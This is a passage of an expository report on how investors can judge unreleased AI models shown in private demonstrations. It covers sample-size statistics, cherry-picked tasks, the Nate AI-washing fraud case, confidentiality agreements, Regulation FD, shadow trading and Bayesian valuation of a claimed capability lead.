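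This was a good test for a private demonstration. The viewer chose the subject, the questions had right answers, and there were enough of them to measure something. The main weakness is that OpenAI knew the subject months in advance. Past exam questions are easy to find, so similar ones could have been in the training data, even by accident. Gates had asked for a model that could answer questions it hadn't specifically trained on, but a viewer can't verify that by watching a demonstration.

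The unplanned questions afterwards were harder to prepare for. Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive who was there, told Axios (*Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI*, 2025) that he, Gates, Nadella and a fourth executive, Rajesh Jha, each tried to stump the model. Guthrie asked about various world leaders and thought the answer deserved an A in an undergraduate exam. Gates asked it to be a doctor explaining a diagnosis to the parents of a sick child. Guthrie called this "the wild moment", and Gates also singled out the answer in his essay. That answer seems to have impressed the room more than the exam did, although it was a response to a single question with no right answer. The part of a demonstration that most persuades an investor may therefore be weak evidence.

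OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that the released model also got the top score on the biology exam, as People Matters' *The age of AI has begun* noted. So the released model matched the demonstration, at least by OpenAI's own measurement.

The demonstration is documented, but its effect on Microsoft's investment is less clear and has to be inferred. By October 2022 Microsoft was adding the technology to its online services, according to Metz and colleagues. It invested $10 billion in January 2023, though OpenAI had earned only about $35 million the previous year, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2023). The investment was nearly 300 times OpenAI's annual revenue, so Microsoft must have been paying for something other than current sales. But it had already invested $3 billion before the dinner, and GeekWire credits a multibillion-dollar investment to a research paper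 by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard, which argued for much larger models.

### Q*, Strawberry and o1

In 2024 OpenAI was working on models that reason at length before they answer, a project first called Q* and later Strawberry. That July, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* cited unnamed sources. Two had seen demonstrations earlier in the year in which the model answered tricky science and math questions that were beyond the commercial models of the time. Four, possibly including one or both of those two, had heard OpenAI tell developers and other outside parties that much better reasoning was about to arrive. Reuters didn't identify any of them as investors.

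The two viewers relied on OpenAI's staff to tell them that they were watching Q*. Anyone at a demonstration has this problem, because the answers may look the same whether they come from the new model, an older model with more computing time, or several models working together. Viewers should write down the model's exact name and version so that they can later ask whether it is the one that went on sale.

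OpenAI released its Strawberry technology as o1 on 12 September 2024, while it was trying to raise billions of dollars. The Information reported that the valuation under discussion was $150 billion and that annualized revenue was about $4 billion. In August, the same outlet had cited one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings who said OpenAI demonstrated Strawberry to US national security officials that summer. No public evidence indicates that OpenAI arranged the meetings to help with fundraising, or that investors saw the same demonstration. But investors could read about it, and a developer gains credibility from having shown its model to officials whose job is to be skeptical.

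The released o1 roughly matched the advance descriptions. Rachel Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that it paused for several seconds before answering and should, according to OpenAI, be able to solve complicated multistep math and coding problems. OpenAI called it a preview and acknowledged that it couldn't yet browse the web or accept uploaded files. The claim people heard in July, that better reasoning was coming soon, was therefore accurate. But the head of one AI startup had imagined a model without hallucinations (confident false statements), and o1 still hallucinated.

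The August reports also said that OpenAI planned to put a smaller, simplified version of Strawberry into its chatbot and use the large version to make training data. An investor who saw the large version would have seen a real capability that customers might never be able to buy. That capability could still be worth paying for if it makes the next model better, but the demonstration isn't evidence about next quarter's product.

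### Cases from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public record of investors using an unreleased model before a 2025 or 2026 funding round. It may have happened without becoming public, because people who see a demonstration have usually promised to keep quiet, and neither side has much reason to advertise it after the deal closes.

The nearest case is the device that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reportedly showed investors in mid-2026. Riley, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a handheld slimmer than an iPhone, with a Qualcomm chip and its own operating system built around xAI's technology. SpaceX reportedly warned investors that the project was at an early stage, that the design might change and that the device might never reach the market. Such warnings would be worth including in any demonstration. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Musk has denied it. Even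 if it is accurate, investors would have learned very little about the AI model inside from seeing a sleek prototype.

Some investors may not ask for a demonstration. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Hit Unicorn Status at Seed Stage* describes startups raising very large sums before any major product launch. Its example is Humans&, a three-month-old lab founded by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. A lab that young probably has little to show, so its investors are mostly relying on the founders' records.

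### What ten tasks can show

Suppose an investor brings ten tasks and the model solves nine. The best single guess is that it would solve 90% of similar tasks, but a sample of ten leaves a lot of room for luck. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, and here it runs from about 55% to 99.7%. A model at the bottom of that range would solve nine or more tasks only about one time in forty, and a model at the top would miss one or more about as rarely. More tasks narrow the range, but slowly:

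| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 98.8% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 96.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95.1% |

By the same method, Gates's 59 out of 60 gives a range of about 91% to nearly 100%. That range applies only to questions like those in the exam, and the calculation assumes the tasks are independent. Ten questions about one contract are closer to a single task, because a model that misreads the contract will get most of them wrong.

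Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a bank that wants to automate payments would need to see it succeed on 299 tasks in a row, which can't be done in an afternoon.

All these figures assume that the developer didn't choose the tasks. Suppose the developer tries its model on 40 tasks, the model solves 20, and the developer shows ten of those. The investor sees ten successes out of ten from a model that fails half the time. If someone had picked the ten at random from the 40, the chance of getting only successes would have been one in 4,588. The investor can guard against this by asking for the full list of 40 and choosing five at random, which gives a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure.

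A demonstration is better evidence for an investor when she chooses the tasks herself. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model is strong and a 70% chance that it is ordinary. A strong model solves 90% of the tasks she cares about, and an ordinary one solves 60%. If the model solves nine of ten tasks that she brought, the chance that it is strong rises to about 80%, because a strong model is nearly ten times as likely as an ordinary one to solve exactly nine. If it solves ten of ten tasks that the developer picked, she should stay at 30%, since the developer could have found ten successes with either kind of model.

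Selected successes show that the model can sometimes do the task. That is enough if the task is to prove a famous conjecture, but not if it is routine work, where customers care how often the model fails.

An unreleased model also has to beat the public one, and small tests are even worse at showing this. Suppose the public model solves six of the investor's ten tasks and the new model solves the same six plus three more. If the models were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance of the new one winning all three tasks on which they differ.

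### Questions to ask

Most of the tricks above depend on the viewer not asking. These questions should expose them:

- Who chose the tasks, and from how many? If the developer did, the investor should ask for the whole list, including failures.
- How many attempts did the model make, and who picked the best? A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. That is perfectly fair if a computer can check the answers, as with many programs and proofs. If an expert had to read all five and pick the right one, the expert did part of the work.
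- What did each solved task cost, including the failures? At $40 an attempt and a 30% success rate, each solved task costs about $133, before paying anyone to check it.
- How much did people help? Staff may have broken the problem into steps, fixed the software that the model was using or nudged it away from a dead end. With the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported, for example, an investor would want to know how much came from Anthropic's mathematician and how much from the unreleased model.
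- Could the developer serve this version to customers? If one task ties up 100 chips for an hour, and each chip costs $3 an hour, the task costs $300. A developer with 100,000 chips to spare could run only 1,000 such tasks at a time.

A developer that expects these questions can design the demonstration around them. For example, the investor could bring 40 tasks in a sealed envelope and draw 20 at random in the room. The public model and the new model would each get one attempt at every task drawn, with the same time limit, and someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer would grade them. Suppose the public model solves 10 tasks and the new one solves 17, with the new model winning on eight and losing on one. If the models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 2% of the time. The demonstration would take perhaps a day and reveal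 20 of the new model's answers. It would also let the developer see the investor's tasks, so the investor shouldn't reuse them to test the developer's competitors.

She should keep the tasks, though, so that she can run them again on the public version if the model comes out in two to four months. A developer that knows this has a good reason not to use special settings in the demonstration, especially if it will need her money again next year. She can't do the second run if the model never comes out, so she may also want the promise of extra shares described earlier.

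### A demonstration with people behind it

Some founders have gone beyond choosing favourable tasks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2025) concerns Nate, a startup whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any online store. It alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million while people in the Philippines and elsewhere placed most of the orders by hand. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges, which, like the complaint, are only allegations.

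According to the complaint, Saniger arranged for an employee of one venture fund to buy something through the app before the fund invested. The purchase went through, and the employee concluded that the AI worked. When the same employee asked how often a human had to step in, Saniger replied in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the websites that mattered most. The fund invested $4 million in April. In June 2021, as Nate closed another round of about $34 million, a member of its automation staff told Saniger that the true automation rate was "essentially zero".

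The complaint also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded. It says he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. An investor who later bought shoes at home would therefore still have seen a staged result. Letting viewers choose their own tasks is not enough to rule out staging if the company knows which tasks are theirs.

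Several checks might have exposed this. Saniger allegedly told one fund that an average order took ten seconds, while the SEC says that manual processing took substantially longer. An investor who timed orders might have noticed the difference. The app was open to the public from July 2020, so investors in the 2021 round could have asked friends to place orders from addresses Nate had never seen and compared the waiting times. A few hundred simultaneous orders would have been even harder for people to handle.

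Checking the accounts could also have helped. The second item on the UT Ventures checklist is the gross margin on AI revenue, the share left after the direct costs of providing the service. That margin should look poor if a person has to complete every purchase. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor in June 2021. Founders sell shares for many innocent reasons, but the sale should have prompted more questions.

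*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says that Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Looking at it would have been the simplest check, but Saniger allegedly restricted access, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes said the data was a trade secret. Most employees didn't know the rate, so talking to a few of them might not have helped. The scheme lasted until a news article cast doubt on the technology in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise its next round and shut down the following January.

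The law firm Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) treats the case as a sign that both authorities will keep pursuing false AI claims, including claims made to investors in private companies. A frontier developer probably could not fake a demonstration using hidden human workers, because no group of people can write a working 5,000-line program in two minutes. It could more easily cheat by using a different system, for example one with a hundred times the normal computing power or one that secretly passes the hardest questions to a competitor's model. The logs would show this, but the developer has legitimate reasons to call them a trade secret, so a refusal to share them is weak evidence of cheating. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent engineer read the logs and tell the investor only which model produced each answer, how many attempts it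 made and what they cost.

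## Confidentiality agreements and securities law: who may be told, and who may trade

An engineer who reads a developer's logs on an investor's behalf must normally sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) first. An NDA binds only the people who sign it, and the developer has to discover any breach and pay lawyers to enforce the agreement. US securities law applies whether or not anyone has signed an NDA, and it gets much stricter when a company lists its shares, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

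### An NDA, clause by clause

Developers don't publish the agreements they use for demonstrations, so the clauses below are the usual ones in a commercial NDA. Applying them to an unreleased model is an inference.

Some NDAs define confidential information as only documents stamped "confidential", which would leave out nearly everything in a live session. A developer's NDA should cover whatever the recipient sees or hears, including the model's name, its outputs and the fact that the meeting happened. Almost every NDA excludes information that is public, that the recipient already knew, that it lawfully got from someone else, or that it developed independently. The exclusion for independent work causes trouble when the recipient is a cloud provider with its own models. If its researchers announce a training method similar to the developer's nine months later, the two companies could argue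 for years about whether the researchers developed it independently.

The permitted-use clause lets the recipient use the information only for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether to invest in the developer. For an investor with many other holdings, this clause matters more than the ban on disclosure. The investor could keep the model secret and still use the knowledge to steer a rival startup or sell shares in a software company, and a promise of secrecy alone may not clearly forbid either.

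Standard confidentiality agreements let the recipient share the information with employees and advisers who "need to know", which at a large fund could mean forty people. A developer can insist on a list of names instead. A supplier's list can exclude anyone who trains models.

Many NDAs last two to five years but protect trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. An unreleased capability may be public in two to four months, while a training recipe could stay valuable for years. A developer could therefore offer a six-month term for the capability and keep the long term for methods. The shorter term would give up little protection and make investors more willing to sign.

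When the term ends, or sooner if the developer asks, the recipient must return or destroy the material, though it can usually keep backups and a copy for its lawyers. The recipient can do this with slides and with outputs saved during temporary access, but people who watched a model prove a theorem will still remember it.

Large technology companies often ask for a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without notes, provided they didn't memorise it on purpose. The clause usually doesn't license any patents. The request is reasonable from the recipient's side, since an engineer who meets a dozen customers a month can't track where each idea came from. But a method such as "we halved the data and doubled the share of synthetic proofs" is easy to remember and could be worth billions. A developer should strike the clause or exclude methods from it, and if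 the recipient won't agree, the developer should show only results. Insider-trading cases often depend on proving that someone broke a promise, and a residuals clause may make that harder to prove when the person traded on a remembered demonstration.

If the recipient breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to order the recipient to stop. The order is of little use once the news is out, and to win damages the developer must prove who leaked, which is hard if twelve firms saw the model. The developer can make a leak easier to trace by showing each firm slightly different tasks. Even if the developer finds the source, few funds could pay for a leak that cost $50 billion, as in the earlier example. Investors probably fear being left out of the next funding round more than they fear a lawsuit.

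A developer should still ask for a signed confidentiality agreement. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so explaining a method to an outsider who has not agreed to keep it confidential could forfeit that protection against everyone.

### What an NDA can't prevent

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An investor who suspects that a developer's staff faked a demonstration can therefore take the evidence to the SEC without the developer's permission.

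The rule also protects people who aren't employees, such as clients. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business agreed to pay $18 million because it had asked clients to sign agreements that kept them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The rule applies to private companies too. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from reporting to it, for example by making them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

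A federal trade-secret statute also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. These protections don't allow an investor who has reported a fake demonstration to also post about it online. An NDA doesn't bind a journalist who never signed one, and it doesn't stop a court from demanding documents.

### Investors who won't sign

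Many venture investors refuse to sign an NDA before a first pitch. A firm that heard 1,000 pitches a year under five-year NDAs would eventually have 5,000 in force, many covering nearly identical ideas. Whenever it backed one startup, several others could accuse it of passing on their secrets. It would also need lawyers to read every agreement. Most founders need the money too badly to insist on an NDA.

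Investors' reasons for refusing NDAs apply less to frontier developers, because there are few such developers, their funding rounds are very large, and investors compete to get in. A fund that turns away a two-person startup's NDA may well sign OpenAI's, particularly during due diligence. If it still refuses, the developer can show it a few benchmark scores and keep the rest for investors who sign.

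Once investors own shares, a shareholders' contract usually gives the larger ones information rights, typically to regular accounts, an annual budget and some access to management, and obliges them to keep what they learn confidential. Such contracts commonly let the company withhold trade secrets and refuse information to competitors. An investor who wants to see each new model before release would therefore have to negotiate for that separately.

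### Asking investors not to fund rivals

In October 2022, OpenAI's leaders considered another form of protection, a "soft promise" from new investors not to invest in competitors. Reid Hoffman, the board member who had tried GPT-4 that summer, had co-founded a rival lab, Inflection. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces messages that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he felt betrayed. Altman thought OpenAI now had the leverage to ask for the promise, and added that only a few companies ever get to do that.

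Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then wrote that he planned to meet Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and "demo dv3" the next day. Dv3 was apparently an internal name for GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months later. Brockman planned to ask whether Collison wanted to take part in the tender, a sale of existing shares, on condition that he didn't invest in competitors building large models.

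The messages that Heath reproduced are unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer planned to show an unreleased model to a possible investor together with an offer of shares. They don't establish that the demonstration took place or that Collison accepted the condition.

Two years later, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in October 2024, OpenAI made a wider request, asking investors in its latest round not to back five companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Sutskever's new lab, Safe Superintelligence. Musk and xAI argued in court that OpenAI and Microsoft had organised an illegal boycott. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to submit a sworn statement from Altman that he had never asked investors not to fund rivals, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

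In court papers, Altman denied that OpenAI had threatened to shut such investors out of later rounds. But he acknowledged telling investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. A non-passive investment is presumably one that brings influence, such as a board seat.

The judge refused to block OpenAI's plans that March. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that she treated news stories about the request to avoid rivals as hearsay, and that xAI admitted it couldn't produce a declaration from any investor. The evidence for that request therefore still comes from unnamed sources, though Altman himself has described the threat to cut off information.

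A promise not to fund rivals deprives them of money, which invites complaints under competition law. Cutting off investors' access to information protects the developer's secrets but still lets them invest where they like. Investors in OpenAI have also funded its rivals. The fund manager Altimeter reportedly joined OpenAI's 2024 round, and Anthropic (2026) lists it among the four firms that led Anthropic's last big private round.

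### What a private company owes its investors

A private company may show a model to one fund and not to another, and it has no general duty to give the other fund the same information later. But it may not deceive either fund. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, covers every purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private companies. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because they leave something out.

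A developer can usually stay silent without breaking securities law. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. A developer that tells investors nothing about its safety tests therefore hasn't violated that provision, but it probably has if it says that the model "did well in safety testing" and leaves out two failures in five tests. The same reasoning applies if it reports a 90% success rate from the best of twenty attempts and lets the investor assume that there was only one. Investors therefore have a good reason to ask about failed tests directly, because the developer must then refuse to answer, tell the truth or commit fraud.

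The law protects silence less when a company or its executives trade with people who know less than they do. Suppose an employee sells shares for $1 million in a tender organised by the developer, at a $400 billion valuation. If the buyer has seen the next model and the company is really worth $600 billion, the employee has sold shares worth $1.5 million. In 2011 the SEC brought a roughly similar case against Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, alleging that it had bought back shares from employees without telling them that private equity firms had valued the company much more highly. A developer that arranges a tender should tell the sellers what the buyers know, or hold the tender after the release.

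### Regulation FD

Listed companies also have to follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which took effect in October 2000. Companies had been warning selected analysts and fund managers about earnings before telling the public. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the rule, also raised the concern that company managers were using information to win favour.

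When a listed company intentionally gives material nonpublic information to certain outsiders, it must publish the same information at the same time. If it didn't realise that the information was material and nonpublic, it must publish within 24 hours of a senior official finding out, or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange if that is later. A company that discovers a mistake on Friday evening therefore has until Monday's opening. A scheduled demonstration of an unreleased model can hardly count as such a mistake, but an executive's answer to an unexpected question might.

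The rule covers only some recipients. The official text, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, lists brokers and dealers, investment advisers and large institutional managers, investment companies, and shareholders who might foreseeably trade on the information. Its wording also includes hedge funds and most venture funds. The rule does not cover ordinary business talks with suppliers and customers, or conversations with reporters and government agencies. So Anthropic can show a model to an intelligence agency without telling the public. It can also tell its own employees, even those who own shares, but they may not trade on what they know.

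Whether an unreleased model is material depends on the company. The SEC included "new products or discoveries" in its list of matters to review carefully, but declined to treat any item on the list as automatically material. A better chatbot could change how investors see Anthropic, but might not change how they see Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. A company can't avoid the rule by disclosing material news in pieces that seem harmless, such as by giving ten analysts one benchmark score each. But it may answer an ordinary question about electricity use, even if a clever analyst can combine the answer with other facts and infer that a large training run has begun.

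The most useful exemption for a developer covers anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. In staff answers, the SEC (2009) explained that this promise is enough even if the recipient doesn't promise not to trade, but that a vaguer promise to obey the securities laws is not. Someone who trades after promising confidentiality could still face an insider-trading case, though the outcome is uncertain. The investor Mark Cuban sold his shares in a search company in 2004 after learning in confidence that it was about to issue new ones. A trial judge dismissed the SEC's case because Cuban had allegedly agreed only to keep the secret, not to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared him in 2013. A careful developer therefore uses an NDA in which the recipient promises both to keep the information confidential and not to trade.

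Investors can't sue a company merely for breaking Regulation FD, and the SEC must show that the official who disclosed the information knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that it was material and nonpublic. Penalties have been small. In 2022 AT&T paid $6.25 million, a record penalty at the time, to settle a case about calls to analysts. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter a developer that hoped to save billions by impressing investors, although the publicity and the risk to those who received the information might.

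The SEC's 2026 reforms do not seem to have amended Regulation FD. The official text, current to 15 July 2026, was last amended in 2011. But a May proposal to let listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, described in Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026), could make the rule more important. Another law firm, SRFC, warns that longer gaps between reports could leave companies holding more unpublished material information. At the current pace, a model could go from first internal use to general release between two half-yearly reports.

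### Around a public offering

A company preparing to go public generally may not offer its shares to the public before it publicly files its S-1, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an illegal offer. Lawyers call this gun-jumping. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 offering, Google included the whole interview in its prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers.

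The SEC's Rule 135 permits a bare notice that an offering is planned. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026, it said that it proposed to sell common stock, that it hadn't set the number of shares or the price, and that the plan depended on the market and other factors. It didn't mention its models' abilities.

Private demonstrations to large investors can continue. Since 2019 the SEC has let any company "test the waters" by meeting large institutions before or after it files. Once the S-1 is public, the company can also hold a road show, a series of meetings at which it and its underwriters pitch the shares. If staff run the model live for an audience, the SEC treats the demonstration much like speech. A recording counts as a written communication and is subject to extra filing or access requirements.

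Regulation FD exempts oral communications in a registered offering after the company files its registration statement. But it applies when a listed company sells shares privately, unless the buyers promise to keep the information confidential. The SEC staff's answers give this example, which would cover a listed developer selling new shares to a cloud provider.

Even with the exemption, investors can sue the company over a misleading prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. So if a demonstration reveals something important enough to change the value of the shares, the company's lawyers will want it in the prospectus, where competitors can read it. A developer approaching a listing may therefore have to disclose its most valuable secret earlier than planned.

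Companies are usually careful about what they say publicly for 25 days after trading begins, while dealers must still give buyers the prospectus. Anthropic published Kaplan's figures on its unreleased models after 15 days, though the rules let a company keep publishing its ordinary factual information. Because the figures are on an open website, Anthropic can now discuss them with any fund, provided investors know to look there for news.

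### Which developers the rules now bind

| Company | Position in early December 2026 | Regulation FD |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Listed since June 2026 | Applies |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Applies |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential filing announced on 8 June 2026 | Doesn't apply yet |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Listed for years | Applies |

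*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the listing set aside up to a fifth of the shares for retail investors. Regulation FD is meant to protect these investors because they will never get a private demonstration. SpaceX reportedly showed investors its AI device before going public. If so, the rules on offerings applied rather than Regulation FD.

OpenAI announced its own confidential IPO filing in June because it expected the news to leak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It added that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. It didn't name them, but choosing which investors see a new model would be one example. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI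 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the listing in the first half of 2027 and reports that OpenAI has lowered its targets for a private round because investors were less interested than it had hoped. OpenAI therefore has an unusually strong motive to show unreleased models to investors, and more legal freedom to do so than Anthropic.

A company that stays private may still lose the freedom to brief investors selectively. A US company with more than $10 million in assets generally has to register its shares with the SEC once 2,000 people hold them, not counting employees who received theirs as pay. Regulation FD then applies even if the shares aren't listed. Most foreign companies are exempt, so a Chinese developer listed in New York could probably brief investors selectively without breaking Regulation FD.

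### Trading one company's shares on another's secret

In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another mid-sized company with cancer drugs, rather than trading Medivation's shares. Incyte's shares rose when news of the Medivation deal came out. The SEC sued him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). The judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit of about $107,000, according to Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First Shadow Trading Case*. The case matters to anyone who learns one company's secret and owns shares in others.

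The SEC had to prove that news about Medivation was material to Incyte. The trial court accepted this because the two companies were connected within a niche part of the drug market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. The SEC also had to prove that Panuwat breached a duty to Medivation by using the news. For this it relied mainly on Medivation's trading policy, which barred employees from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", including significant partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte wasn't on it, but the trial judge read the list as a set of examples.

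A federal appeals court heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump reported that one of the three judges called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another was more skeptical of Panuwat's arguments. The firm expected him to win a new trial at most. The appeal appears to be undecided. A ruling for the SEC would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept this theory.

The theory fits some AI demonstrations better than it fits Panuwat's options trade. An NDA that limits the use of information to evaluating an investment is clearer than Medivation's policy, so a court could find a breach more easily. Materiality depends on what the model did. If it rebuilt a popular accounting program in two days, that bears directly on the companies that sell accounting software. A good score on a general benchmark could help or harm thousands of companies, and the SEC would struggle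 to show that it was material to any particular one.

### One demonstration in four settings

Suppose a developer shows a fund an unreleased model that can rebuild an accounting program in two days. Staff say the release is three months away.

A private developer can hold this meeting and tell nobody else, but it must not fake the result or tell half-truths about it. The fund can then buy new shares from the developer, because both sides of the sale know about the model. Buying shares from a former employee who doesn't know about the model is riskier, especially if the developer arranges the sale. The fund may not have signed an NDA, in which case the developer is relying on the fund to keep the information confidential out of courtesy and a wish to be invited to future meetings.

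Now suppose the developer is listed and the fund already owns $2 billion of its shares. Unless the fund promises confidentiality, the developer must publish the news at the same time as it tells the fund, so there is little point in a private meeting. The promise makes the meeting legal, but the fund should then stop trading the developer's shares until the news is public or out of date. If the shares fall by 20% in the meantime, the fund loses $400 million on paper and can't safely sell. Some funds will therefore decline to look, and others will ask for a "cleansing" date, by which the developer must publish whatever is still material. A developer that agrees to one commits to a public announcement about a model that might not be ready, so it should check with its safety team before signing.

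A chip maker that owns shares in a listed developer is both a supplier and a shareholder. Regulation FD does not cover ordinary business talks, such as those about how many chips the new model needs, but it does apply if the developer could foresee that the chip maker would trade on what it learned. The simplest solution is for the chip maker to expressly promise confidentiality and set up a barrier between the engineers who see the model and the staff who manage its investments. A lock-up, a contract that stops early shareholders from selling for a period after a listing (often 180 days), makes a sale less foreseeable but may not stop the chip maker from buying more. The chip maker must also watch trading in its own shares, because its engineers may know something material about their employer if the model will need twice as many chips as analysts expect.

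In the last case, the fund sells short $500 million of shares in accounting software companies after the meeting, so it profits if they fall. The shares drop by 8% when the model comes out, and the fund makes $40 million. If the fund had signed an NDA that let it use the information only to evaluate an investment in the developer, the SEC could argue that it deceived the developer by secretly using the information to trade. The fund might have to give up the $40 million and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, for a total of up to $160 million. This argument doesn't depend on whether the developer is listed, because the fund traded shares in the software companies.

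If the fund had signed nothing and had no other duty to the developer, the SEC would have a much weaker case, since US law doesn't forbid trading merely because one side knows more. The result could also change if the fund had told the developer about its plan, because the Supreme Court reasoned in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that someone who tells the source of the information that he will trade on it hasn't deceived the source. A developer could in principle permit the trade, which would reward an early investor at the expense of whoever buys the software shares. Courts haven't tested such an arrangement with an AI model, so a fund that traded with permission would still take a legal risk. Developers can avoid the problem by forbidding trades in any company that the demonstration might affect, for at least as long as the model stays secret.

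## Pricing a company on capability that few have seen

An investor who has seen a demonstration, and may legally act on it, still has to decide how much more to pay. The demonstration changes her estimate of the probability that the company has a valuable lead, and the price she should accept depends on that estimate.

### From a demonstration to a price

Suppose a developer is worth $3 trillion if its lead over rivals is real and $300 billion if it isn't. An investor who sees a 10% chance of a real lead should value the company at 10% of $3 trillion plus 90% of $300 billion, or $570 billion. At 30%, the value rises to $1.11 trillion, an increase of $27 billion for each percentage point.

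Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, determines how good the demonstration must be to justify that change. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Dividing the new odds by the old gives

(3/7) ÷ (1/9) ≈ 3.9

So the demonstration the investor saw must be about 3.9 times as likely if the lead is real as if it is not. She can estimate this ratio by asking how often a company without a lead could give the same demonstration. The table uses a rate of 90% for a company with a real lead.

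| Chance that a company without a lead could do the same | How many times likelier with a real lead | Probability of a real lead afterwards | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | $570 billion |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | $686 billion |
| 23% | 3.9 | 30% | $1,110 billion |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | $1,650 billion |
| 2% | 45 | 83% | $2,550 billion |

A session belongs near the top of the table if the developer picked the tasks, but it might belong in the middle if the investor drew them at random.

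Even a perfect demonstration may not justify $1,110 billion, because a "real lead" requires the model to be as good as it looked, rivals to take a long time to match it, and the company to turn the advantage into profit. Suppose the investor got her 10% by multiplying probabilities of 40%, 50% and 50% for these three conditions. If the demonstration removes all doubt about the model, the first probability rises to 100% and the other two don't change. The probability of a real lead is then 25%, which makes the company worth $975 billion.

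The biggest problem is probably how long a lead lasts. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. With a six-month half-life, a sixteenth of a lead remains after two years, but a $3 trillion valuation depends on profits much further in the future. PitchBook puts more weight on switching costs, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is deeply embedded in its customers' systems. Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026) questions how durable the growth is. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and prices per unit of usage are falling fast.

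Anthropic's third quarter gives the doubters some support. Revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, after growing by about 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's public models compared less well with rivals', including customers' dislike of several versions of Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth of 47% in three months is still extraordinary, but a rival's good model seems able to affect sales within a quarter.

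### When other investors follow the lead

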